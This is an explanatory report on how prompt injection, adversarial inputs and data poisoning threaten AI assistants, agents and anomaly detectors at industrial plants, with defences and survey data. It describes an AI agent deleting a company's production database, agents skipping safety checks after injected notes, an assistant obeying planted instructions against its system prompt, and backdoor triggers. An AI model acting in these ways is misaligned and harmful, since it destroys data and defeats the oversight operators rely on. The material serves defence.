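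Reports also conflict on whether the data came back, but PocketOS most likely lost access to its recent data for about two days and then recovered it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes customers who could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. Crane's first post, on 25 April, said the company had restored a three-month-old backup, and Techzine reported that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. These accounts match the situation in the first days, before Railway restored the data from separate off-site copies, which it keeps for disasters and which the deletion had made to look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the recovery apparently complete. In Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and Railway's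 chief executive confirm the recovery and say it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The later accounts are given more weight here because they come from both parties.

The token's permissions determined how much the agent could delete, and the off-site copies kept the loss from becoming permanent. Neither depended on why the agent deleted the data. If an agent at Eastmoor held an administrator's password for the historian, an injected instruction and a mistake would produce the same delete command, and the historian would execute it.

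### Tests on industrial assistants and agents

Agents already work with real control systems. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes one that runs experiments on a working particle accelerator and connects directly to its control system and archive of readings. So far, few tests have examined how well such agents resist prompt injection, and the main ones used simulated plants or invented documents.

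#### Industrial paperwork

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, ran the largest of these tests, on assistants that turn one document into another. They gave five models six industrial tasks, such as writing work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, or inspection reports from inspectors' notes. They planted instructions either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions hidden in the document, as in the Eastmoor example, succeeded 57% of the time.

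The average reflects the choice of models more than it reflects industry. Three of the models were small open ones with seven or eight billion parameters, and injection succeeded against them 84% to 90% of the time. The rate was 56% for OpenAI's ageing GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives inconsistently.

Attempts to make the model falsify a fact worked best in every task, and their success rate reached 97% for maintenance work orders. The Claude model resisted nearly all attempts to make it leak information or change the format, but attempts at falsification succeeded against it in 45% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that a note saying a value is wrong and needs correcting looks like normal work, whereas an order to ignore earlier instructions looks suspicious.

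Watson and colleagues counted successes by searching the output for the planted text. In one case the Claude model kept the correct price and added a warning that quoted the false one. If the search counted warnings like this, the reported falsification rate for that model is too high. In another case a warning leaked data by repeating the confidential reference number that the model was supposed to withhold.

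#### A power grid

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested agents that decide whether solar installations may feed more power into a simulated local grid. Too much power pushes the voltage above its limit. An attacker falsified the installations' readings to make unsafe requests look safe, but the agents could also check customers' electricity meters, which the attacker didn't control.

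Three Claude 5.5 models usually checked the meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. Xia then added a note from a company that manages solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku, the smallest model, approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one, after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. A separate program that checked each decision against the meters blocked all three unsafe approvals. Three failures are too few to rank the models, but they show that a single sentence in a data field can sometimes stop an agent from making an optional check.

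#### A nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put a team of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear plant. Attackers posed as outsiders, managers or suppliers, or controlled another AI system that the team consulted. They could send up to ten messages per session. The plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of 149 recorded attack sessions, depending on the model.

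The outcome here was physical danger rather than data loss, but the results are relevant to any company choosing a model or a defence. A third of the sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another. Added defences lowered the attack success rate for some models and raised it for others.

#### Plant databases

Direct evidence is scarcest for plant databases. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a way to detect injection, includes a test agent that monitors a production line and connects to control systems and databases of sensor readings. The agent's system prompt tells it only to read data, limits each query to 100 data points and forbids exports of raw data. To rely on such limits, a plant would also have to set them in the database account, where an injected instruction can't change them. More evidence may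 come from a testbed for AI agents in operational technology, which the US Department of Energy released in July 2026, according to Xia.

### How often injection succeeds against current models

General tests of prompt injection are far more common. The security company Gray Swan runs some of the most widely cited ones. TechFeed reports that Gray Swan built one benchmark with Anthropic and the British and US government institutes for AI testing, using 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the results that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives newer figures from Gray Swan's public tracker.

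| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 2.3% | UA.News |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 2.5% | UA.News |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | | 94.3% | UA.News |

The two sets of results may come from different attacks, so a small difference between a Claude and a Gemini model means little. The gap between the best closed models and Nemotron, which anyone can download, is too large to explain that way. UA.News reports that open models were generally more vulnerable in these tests. An industrial company may choose an open model so that it can run the assistant on its own servers and keep its data in-house, but that model may be much easier for attackers to turn against the data.

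*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its newer model, GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so almost 3% of attacks using instructions hidden in documents and web pages succeeded.

#### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who can send Eastmoor one doctored report can send fifteen, so the second column of figures is usually the relevant one. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

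1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For Opus 5 this predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, a little above the measured 2.0%. The difference is larger for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, where the formula predicts 38% and 99%. Some targets evidently resist repeated attempts while others give way quickly, so Eastmoor can't tell from an average rate which kind its own assistant is.

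Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the setting in which the model works. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker's success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on. By the summer, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

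#### What a zero is worth

Training has progressed quickly, but a test in which no attack succeeds covers only the attacks it included. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that agent, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. The attack arranged files so that the agent would run the attacker's code while carrying out an ordinary request, and it contained no harmful instruction for the model to refuse.

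Other security companies report successful attacks on leading models. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office work that includes data theft and ransomware, is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Reco planted a note in a customer record that an assistant based on Claude Fable 5 was reading. The system prompt prohibited following instructions found in records, but the assistant still looked up an unrelated company's deals. These companies profit from worry about AI security, so their examples are better evidence that an attack is possible than of how often it would work.

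### Filters and training compared with limits outside the model

Eastmoor can try to keep injected instructions from reaching the model, choose a model trained to be less likely to follow them, or limit what happens if it does. Filters and training are easy to add because they don't take features away from staff. They also stop most crude attacks. For an assistant that only answers questions from harmless documents, a 2% attack success rate might be acceptable.

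That rate is harder to accept when one successful attack can expose every recipe in the document store. The attacker chooses the wording and can keep changing it, as the EchoLeak researchers did to pass Microsoft's filter. The best attacks look like ordinary work, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine maintenance reports. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

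A limit outside the model doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the assistant's account can read only the documents the technician asking the question is allowed to see, no prompt can make it retrieve others. If the software can send messages only to addresses on a list that Eastmoor controls, the message to the false service desk fails. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete data can't do so, even if it reads an instruction to.

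Such limits can have gaps. In EchoLeak, the browser correctly enforced its list of approved addresses, but one approved service forwarded requests to the attacker. OpenAI's first rule about web addresses also had a gap. Engineers could find and fix these specific errors, but nobody can similarly go through a model's parameters and remove its tendency to follow planted text.

Another outside limit is to have a person approve risky actions. Researchers found in 2025 that Amazon Q and Kiro, another AWS coding tool, could run certain commands without asking after reading a malicious file. AWS says in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that it responded by requiring human confirmation, though in Kiro only in supervised mode. But confirmation slows people down, and companies are under pressure to remove it. Heaton notes that since mid-August 2026, Claude Code has by default used an automatic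 check instead of asking for permission. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway started delaying deletions by 48 hours, so staff can undo a mistake without having to approve every step.

In Xia's experiments, making the checking program compulsory reduced violations only for an agent that never used it voluntarily. When the checker was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, and making it compulsory did not reduce their violations. Almost all the remaining violations were cases the checker had wrongly passed. A simple script that never checked caused 72 violations when the checker was optional and none when it was compulsory, although it also got no power released. Compulsory checks are still useful because an injected note can make a careful agent skip optional ones.

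The checker also needs information that the attacker can't alter. A conventional safety check that relied on the same falsified readings as the agents approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1% for the version that used independent meters.

For Eastmoor, the safest arrangement is to separate the jobs. The assistant that reads contractors' reports should have no way to send anything out, and a tool that sends orders to suppliers should take only a part number and quantity that a technician has entered. Neither should be able to delete anything. This is less convenient, and it doesn't prevent the attack that worked best in the tests by Watson and colleagues. An assistant with no outgoing connection and no write permission can still repeat a false pressure limit from a doctored report, and a technician can enter it in a work order. Watson and colleagues recommend checking such values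 against several independent sources. At Eastmoor, one of these would be the original drawing, provided the contractor can't edit it too.

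## How false readings and poisoned training data corrupt records and silence alarms

A doctored report can put a false value in Eastmoor's records only if a technician copies it. False sensor readings can enter records without anyone copying them, because plant software often stores both the readings and a model's label for them automatically. If an intruder alters the reactor temperature readings before they reach the anomaly detector, the detector may label an overheated batch "normal". The historian then stores that false label. Quality staff may release the batch because of it, and engineers may use the same record to train the next version of the detector.

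Fooling a model can also lead to data loss indirectly. Suppose Eastmoor adds an intrusion detector, a model that looks for signs of an attack in network traffic or process readings. An intruder who silences it has more time to copy recipes or delete historian records by ordinary means before anyone notices.

Either harm can come from evasion (false inputs) or poisoning (tampered training data).

### How small changes add up

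An example detector multiplies three readings by fixed weights, adds the results to get a score, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 1.0. Engineers have scaled each reading so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.

score = 0.5 × temperature − 0.3 × pressure + 0.2 × flow

The true readings in the table give a score of 1.05, so the alarm should sound. An attacker who can change each reading by 0.1 lowers the ones with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight.

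| Reading | Weight | True value | Altered value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.05 |
| Pressure | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.03 |
| Flow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

The score falls to 0.95 and the alarm stays silent. If the reactor temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the attacker has changed it by only 0.2 °C. With each reading moved by at most ε, the largest possible shift in the score is

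ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

If an attacker can change each of three sensor readings by up to 0.1, and the sensors' weights have magnitudes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker can shift the model's score by up to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1. The possible shift grows with each added sensor. With fifty sensors and the same average weight of one third, the attacker could shift the score by about 1.7 while still changing each reading by no more than 0.1. Random errors of the same size would typically shift it by about 0.24, because they largely cancel each other out. Engineers may use smaller weights when they add sensors, but the advantage of coordinated changes over random ones still grows with the number of sensors.

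A neural network has no fixed weight for each reading, so the attacker calculates which way to move each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇L(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the set of true readings, *y* is the correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives how the loss would change if each reading rose slightly. The attacker uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every reading by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For the linear detector, this method gives the changes in the table.

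### Tests on fault diagnosis

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) tests six attacks on neural networks that diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical production line that is a standard test case for fault diagnosis. The version used has 52 signals and 28 types of fault. The three networks tested are a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a gated recurrent network (GRU) and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). Each diagnosis uses the 52 signals at 32 time steps, so an attacker can adjust 1,664 numbers.

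The table gives the share of correct diagnoses when the attacker moves each number by at most 0.03 standard deviations.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | MLP | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Random noise | Nothing | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| FGSM on a copy of the model | Recorded inputs and outputs | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| FGSM | The model file | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD): FGSM in many small steps | The model file | 49% | 48% | 47% |
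| DeepFool: steps towards the nearest wrong diagnosis | The model file | 50% | 46% | 51% |
| Carlini and Wagner: searches for the smallest sufficient change | The model file | 50% | 49% | 48% |

The attack on a copy of the model needs only recorded inputs and outputs, as in model extraction, yet it did almost as much damage as FGSM with the real model file. Keeping the file secret therefore gives little protection against an intruder who can read the data stream.

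These results are worrying, but they don't show how often an attacker could silence an alarm. Pozdnyakov and colleagues let every attack alter all 52 signals. They also counted every wrong diagnosis as an error, even when a network misclassified one fault as another, which would still bring an engineer to the machine. The networks were fragile even without an attacker. Random noise of 0.06 standard deviations cut the TCN's accuracy to 55%, so a badly calibrated sensor might also cause wrong diagnoses.

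An attacker may need to alter only one reading. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) describes an attack that does this without access to the model's parameters. On Tennessee Eastman data, it succeeded almost as often as the strongest comparable white-box attack, which changed every variable, and on a dataset of steel-plate faults it succeeded more often. The method also chooses the variable so that the altered sample does not stand out when engineers plot the data in two or three dimensions. With the linear detector, an attacker who alters only one reading has to change it more. Lowering the score to 0.95 through temperature alone takes a change of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

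### What an intruder in a real plant can change

The first studies of industrial intrusion detectors mainly showed that attackers could fool them. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) credits Zizzo and colleagues (2020) with showing that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors can do this. Zizzo's team needed to control an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026). Anthi and colleagues (2021) showed that altered inputs also weaken other machine-learning defences in industry.

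An intruder who has taken over one controller can falsify the readings that pass through it, but readings from the rest of the plant remain accurate. The false readings have to agree with the accurate ones to escape detection. If a tank's level stays constant while its inlet flow doubles, a detector that has learned how the two move together will flag the mismatch. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) built these limits into their attacks in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*.

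A common kind of attack detector uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces abnormal readings less well, so a large average error sets off the alarm. The simplest way to evade it is a replay attack, in which the intruder records a day of normal readings and plays them back during the sabotage. On a simulated water network with 43 sensors, replaying all of them cut the detector's recall (the share of attack readings it flags) from 60% to zero. Replaying fewer than 40 generally raised recall, because the old flow readings did not match the live tank levels.

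A replay attack can succeed with fewer than the roughly 95% of sensors that Erba and colleagues conclude it needs. In the same network, an attacker who replayed readings from only the sensors connected to one controller cut the detector's recall to 36%.

Two attacks that chose false values more carefully worked better when the intruder could alter only a few sensors. In the white-box attack, the intruder finds the reading with the largest error and tries other values from its normal range, repeating this until the total error falls below the alarm threshold. On a real water-distribution test plant, this cut the detector's recall from 68% to 12% by altering 4 of 82 sensors. In the black-box attack, the intruder listens to normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it and passes the abnormal readings through the autoencoder to make them look normal. An intruder altering one controller's sensors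 cut recall to 36% with access to the whole plant's data and to 45% with access to only that controller's data.

The calculation in the black-box attack took about five milliseconds per reading, fast enough to use while a plant is running. In a live trial, the detector caught four of five acts of sabotage when the attacker did not conceal them and none when the attacker did, although this attacker could change every sensor.

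These recall figures count individual readings, not whole attacks, so a detector that still flags 45% of the readings during an hour of sabotage would very probably alert somebody. Limits on the attacker therefore offer real protection against an outsider with access at only one point, but much less against someone who also has the detector's file.

#### Attacks on timing

An intruder can avoid some of these limits by changing the timing of events instead of the readings. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues tested this in *Baiting AI* (2026) on a liquid-mixing rig with a real Siemens controller. Their software learned by trial and error when to disturb the process slightly, so that valves and pumps wore out sooner and the mixture got worse. Recall in five neural-network detectors fell by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about them, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95%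 with full knowledge.

Pasikhani and colleagues expect such attacks to transfer best to blending, dosing and filtration, where buffer tanks and ordinary variation hide small delays. Eastmoor's reactors run this kind of process, so its historian could hold a complete set of plausible readings for a batch that was slightly wrong.

Ennaji and colleagues hid malicious network traffic from intrusion detectors by shifting the timing of its packets. Such detectors usually count and average packets over fixed time windows. With ten-second windows, delaying a packet from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds moves it into the next window. Enough of these shifts change the averages the detector receives. The attacker never queries the detector and needs no sample of normal traffic. The attack weakened detection only for types of malicious traffic with enough packets to redistribute, and detection of other types was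 almost unaffected.

#### Explanations as a guide for attackers

Many plants want a detector to show which readings caused an alarm, so that operators can judge the alarm. An attacker can use the same explanation to choose which readings to alter. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) found in tests on smart-grid equipment that explanation tools helped with evasion, poisoning and copying the model. Sánchez Collado also stresses that altered grid data must stay physically plausible and obey the communication protocol, which makes good explanations more useful to an attacker. Eastmoor should give explanations to the operators who need them and keep them out of widely shared dashboards.

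### Poisoning through routine retraining

Processes change as pumps wear, suppliers vary and seasons pass, so a detector trained two years ago gives more and more false alarms. Engineers deal with this by retraining it on recent data from the historian. Most industrial anomaly detectors learn only from data that engineers believe is normal, so a detector learns to treat anything an attacker gets into that data as normal too.

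This can happen gradually. Suppose a simple detector raises an alarm at pressures more than 5% above the highest value in last month's data, and engineers update it monthly. An intruder who raises the recorded pressure by 4% each month never sets it off. After six updates, the detector accepts pressures 27% above the original maximum. Operators would probably notice such a crude drift in pressure, but they may not watch each of several hundred signals as closely.

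Training data can also become poisoned without an intruder in the historian. Ozbek and colleagues describe how attack records may enter the normal archive because someone failed to label them, set the wrong start and end times, or merged two exports carelessly. In August 2026 they tested how this affects eleven detectors, using data from a water-treatment test plant. They added attack records to the normal training data, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of it. At 1%, this meant roughly 2,800 attack records among 277,000 normal ones.

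They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows seven of the eleven.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training | Attack readings missed, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
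| Local outlier factor | Density of similar training records | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Plain autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training records | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Distance from the main patterns in the data | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
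| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

A buyer who relied on the ranking on clean data would have chosen some of the detectors that performed worst after poisoning. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack records to the training data cut the LSTM autoencoder's score to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's to 0.34. Detectors that compare each reading with similar training records are vulnerable because one stored attack record can make a later attack look familiar. PCA summarises the whole dataset, so a few bad records barely change the summary.

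Poisoning did not weaken the isolation forest's performance, but the model already missed 42% of attack readings, so an attacker might not need to poison it. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and the SVM as a compromise, since both also train quickly.

For most detectors, the researchers divided the records at random, so an injected record and a test record could come from moments apart in the same attack. This makes contamination look more harmful than it would be against a new kind of attack. But the test was also milder than real conditions, because the researchers set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled examples of attacks, which few plants have. Attackers can also target the threshold itself. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites one attack that poisons the calculation of an alarm threshold and another that corrupts archived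 load records before anyone trains a power-grid detector on them.

Adding random noise to normal records had little effect on any of the eleven detectors. The test used only one level of noise and provides little evidence of how the detectors would handle an attacker who gradually changes records in a consistent direction.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

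Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. One hundred documents were too few to create a backdoor, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

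The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. This result is more relevant to Eastmoor, which will never train a language model from scratch but might fine-tune one on old work orders. A contractor who wrote a few hundred of those work orders could poison the model, however large the archive is. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 examples of refusals (about 90) made over 90% of triggered attacks succeed.

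A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance, but it does not lose data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An industrial backdoor would have to be subtler, for instance giving a wrong torque setting whenever a question names a particular valve, and none of these studies tested that.

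Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly made a backdoor less effective, and in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* a clean round of preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers) disabled it. Eastmoor can't count on this, because ordinary tests might not show whether the backdoor had gone. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for clean models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples.

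Reviewing training examples one at a time, or testing the suspicious ones alone, can also underestimate the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set may fail to create a backdoor by itself, yet succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned ones.

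### What the defences cost

#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers alter some of the training inputs as an attacker would but keep the correct labels. Pozdnyakov and colleagues compared this with four other defences and with a combination of their own. The table gives their results for the TCN. The column for slight noise (0.015 standard deviations) shows roughly how much each defence reduces accuracy in daily use. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks at 0.15 standard deviations.

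| Defence | What it does | Slight noise | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on altered readings as well | 77% | 75% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs the readings before diagnosis | 75% | 66% |
| Quantization | Rounds readings to 32 levels | 82% | 39% |
| Gradient regularization | Discourages sharp reactions to small changes | 79% | 22% |
| Defensive distillation | Trains a second network on the first one's softened outputs | 91% | 32% |
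| Quantization with adversarial training | Combines the two | 86% | 48% |

Only adversarial training withstood all the attacks, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 77%. That means 130 more wrong diagnoses in every thousand, even when there is no attack. Training against a single strength of FGSM kept accuracy at 90% but left the network vulnerable to attacks half or twice as strong. Defensive distillation gave 87% accuracy against FGSM at this strength, mostly by hiding the gradient. An attacker who calculated the changes on a copy of the network brought accuracy down to 32%.

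Erba and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not suit detectors that learn only from normal data, because the engineers have no attack examples to label. Pasikhani and colleagues got around this by generating examples with their own attack software and training stronger detectors on them. A plant that did the same would need a test rig and people who can build such attacks.

#### Physical consistency checks

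A physical check uses a law that the attacker can't change. For example, if Eastmoor's meters show 100 litres a minute entering a tank and 90 leaving, the volume in the tank must rise by 10 litres a minute. To pass the check, an intruder who falsifies the tank's level must also falsify at least one of the flows, and each flow appears in another balance further along the pipe. The check needs no training data, so an attacker can't poison it.

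Meters are never exact, so the check needs a tolerance, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping false readings within it. A tolerance of 1 litre a minute on that tank allows 1,440 litres a day to go missing. Somebody also has to write the balances and update them whenever the piping changes. Many quantities that matter to a medicine maker, such as the purity of an intermediate product, cannot be calculated from a simple balance.

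Checking readings against physical laws is a plausible defence, but the evidence for it is limited. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* reports that attackers have begun to restrict their changes to physically consistent ones, and it found no study measuring how much a strict conservation law reduces an attacker's options. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test such checks, so it remains unknown whether one would have caught their attack.

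#### Independent sensors

A second thermometer helps only if the attacker can't alter its readings by the same route. If both thermometers send their readings through one controller, an intruder there can falsify both. Eastmoor would need to connect the second one to a different network, or have someone read a local gauge and write the value down. The safety check in Xia's power-grid experiments worked far better with separate meters.

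Plants could also have sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so that an intruder on the network can't change them unnoticed. Erba and colleagues say that fully authenticated signals would eventually prevent their attack at process level, but would burden normal operations. Many devices in plants are also decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. Signing would not stop an intruder who has taken over the historian or the detector's computer, unless the signature stays with the reading and someone checks it there.

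Both measures are too expensive to use on every sensor. Eastmoor could start with the few readings staff use to decide whether to release a batch, since a false value there does the most harm to its records.

#### Tracked data origin

Preventing poisoning requires control over what enters the training set. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* recommends recording where data came from, restricting who may change it and regularly checking models against trusted datasets. Eastmoor would need to record the sensor, time, export and every later edit for its training data, and keep a frozen copy of the data used to train each version of a model. As part of the acceptance tests, before a retrained detector goes live, engineers can run it and its predecessor on the same trusted examples and investigate any attack that only the old one catches.

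Because small amounts of poison can be effective, limiting the number of documents each contributor may supply is safer than limiting their share of the fine-tuning text, although no one has established a safe number. In an archive of 100,000 work orders, a rule that no contractor may supply more than 1% of the text allows about 1,000 documents, four times the number of poisoned documents that worked in the study by Souly and colleagues.

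Automatic screening of new data is useful but can't replace these records. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes an attack that changes the data engineers use to design a controller. The changes can badly destabilise the resulting system without changing the data's anomaly score, so a screen that uses this score wouldn't detect them.

Tracking takes staff time, and holding new data back for review keeps the detector out of date for longer, so it gives more false alarms. Tracking also proves only where a reading came from, so if someone has tampered with the thermometer itself, Eastmoor will have a complete history of a false reading. But once an independent measurement exposes the fault, that history shows which batches and detector versions used the false readings. Without it, Eastmoor might have to distrust every batch made since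 the sensor was last known to be accurate.

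## What surveys and incident records show about how often this happens

Laboratory tests show which attacks on models are possible, but not how often anyone tries them on models in daily use. Evidence of how often this happens comes from surveys of people who build models, studies of companies that have had a data breach, and public collections of incidents, but very little of it concerns factories.

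### What practitioners report

In an early Microsoft survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Ten were cybersecurity firms, and the closest to a factory was a food processor. The interviewers asked which attack would harm the organisation most, not which attacks it had experienced. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model theft with six. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies, the route criminals later used in the LiteLLM attack. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems at all.

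For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously online. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had encountered a "circumvention" of an AI-based workflow, product or system.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
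| Other ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on a model, and that may be an overcount. Two of the evasion cases were self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other three reports were of job applicants who gamed a hiring system, a vague case of a model retrained to give false outputs, and workers who sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared automation would replace them. Nobody described membership inference or model theft in answer to this question. Elsewhere in the survey, a few people said they had seen poisoning, but one case was a badly configured filter and another was a penetration test.

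Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents, who most often worked in healthcare and IT security, through their own contacts and online groups. The survey predates the spread of language-model assistants, so it does not cover prompt injection.

The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), gives almost no evidence of how often attacks happen. It questioned 12 professionals, some of whom were recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but attackers may never exploit those vulnerabilities. The academic half of the comparison consisted of 15 students who tried out two training exercises.

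### IBM's breach studies

The most quoted figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, in which 13% of organisations reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach. Of those, 97% lacked proper AI access controls. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the interviews, and IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* points out that IBM sells security products of the kind the findings favour.

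All 600 organisations studied had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025, so the 13% is not a share of companies in general. If one company in ten had a breach in a year (a made-up figure), the share with an AI-related breach would be about 1.3%. The study also excluded very small and very large breaches, and those it included involved between 2,960 and 113,620 compromised records. The theft of a single recipe from a plant like Eastmoor might not qualify, however valuable the recipe was.

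Manufacturers and chemical companies made up 12% of the sample, and energy companies made up 8%. If AI incidents were spread evenly across sectors, about nine manufacturers or chemical companies and six energy companies would have had one. Those numbers are too small to support any conclusion about industry.

#### Routes and losses in the 2025 study

About 78 organisations had an AI incident, and they could name more than one type. Of these organisations, 30% named supply-chain compromise (including compromised apps and plug-ins), 24% named model inversion, 21% evasion, 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning.

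The figure for model inversion is surprising because it implies that about 19 companies knew someone had reconstructed sensitive data from a model's outputs. Nobody described such an attack to Grosse and colleagues three years earlier. Respondents may have used the term loosely, for instance for a chatbot that revealed a confidential document. The interviewees ranged from security staff to chief executives, and the study relied on their descriptions.

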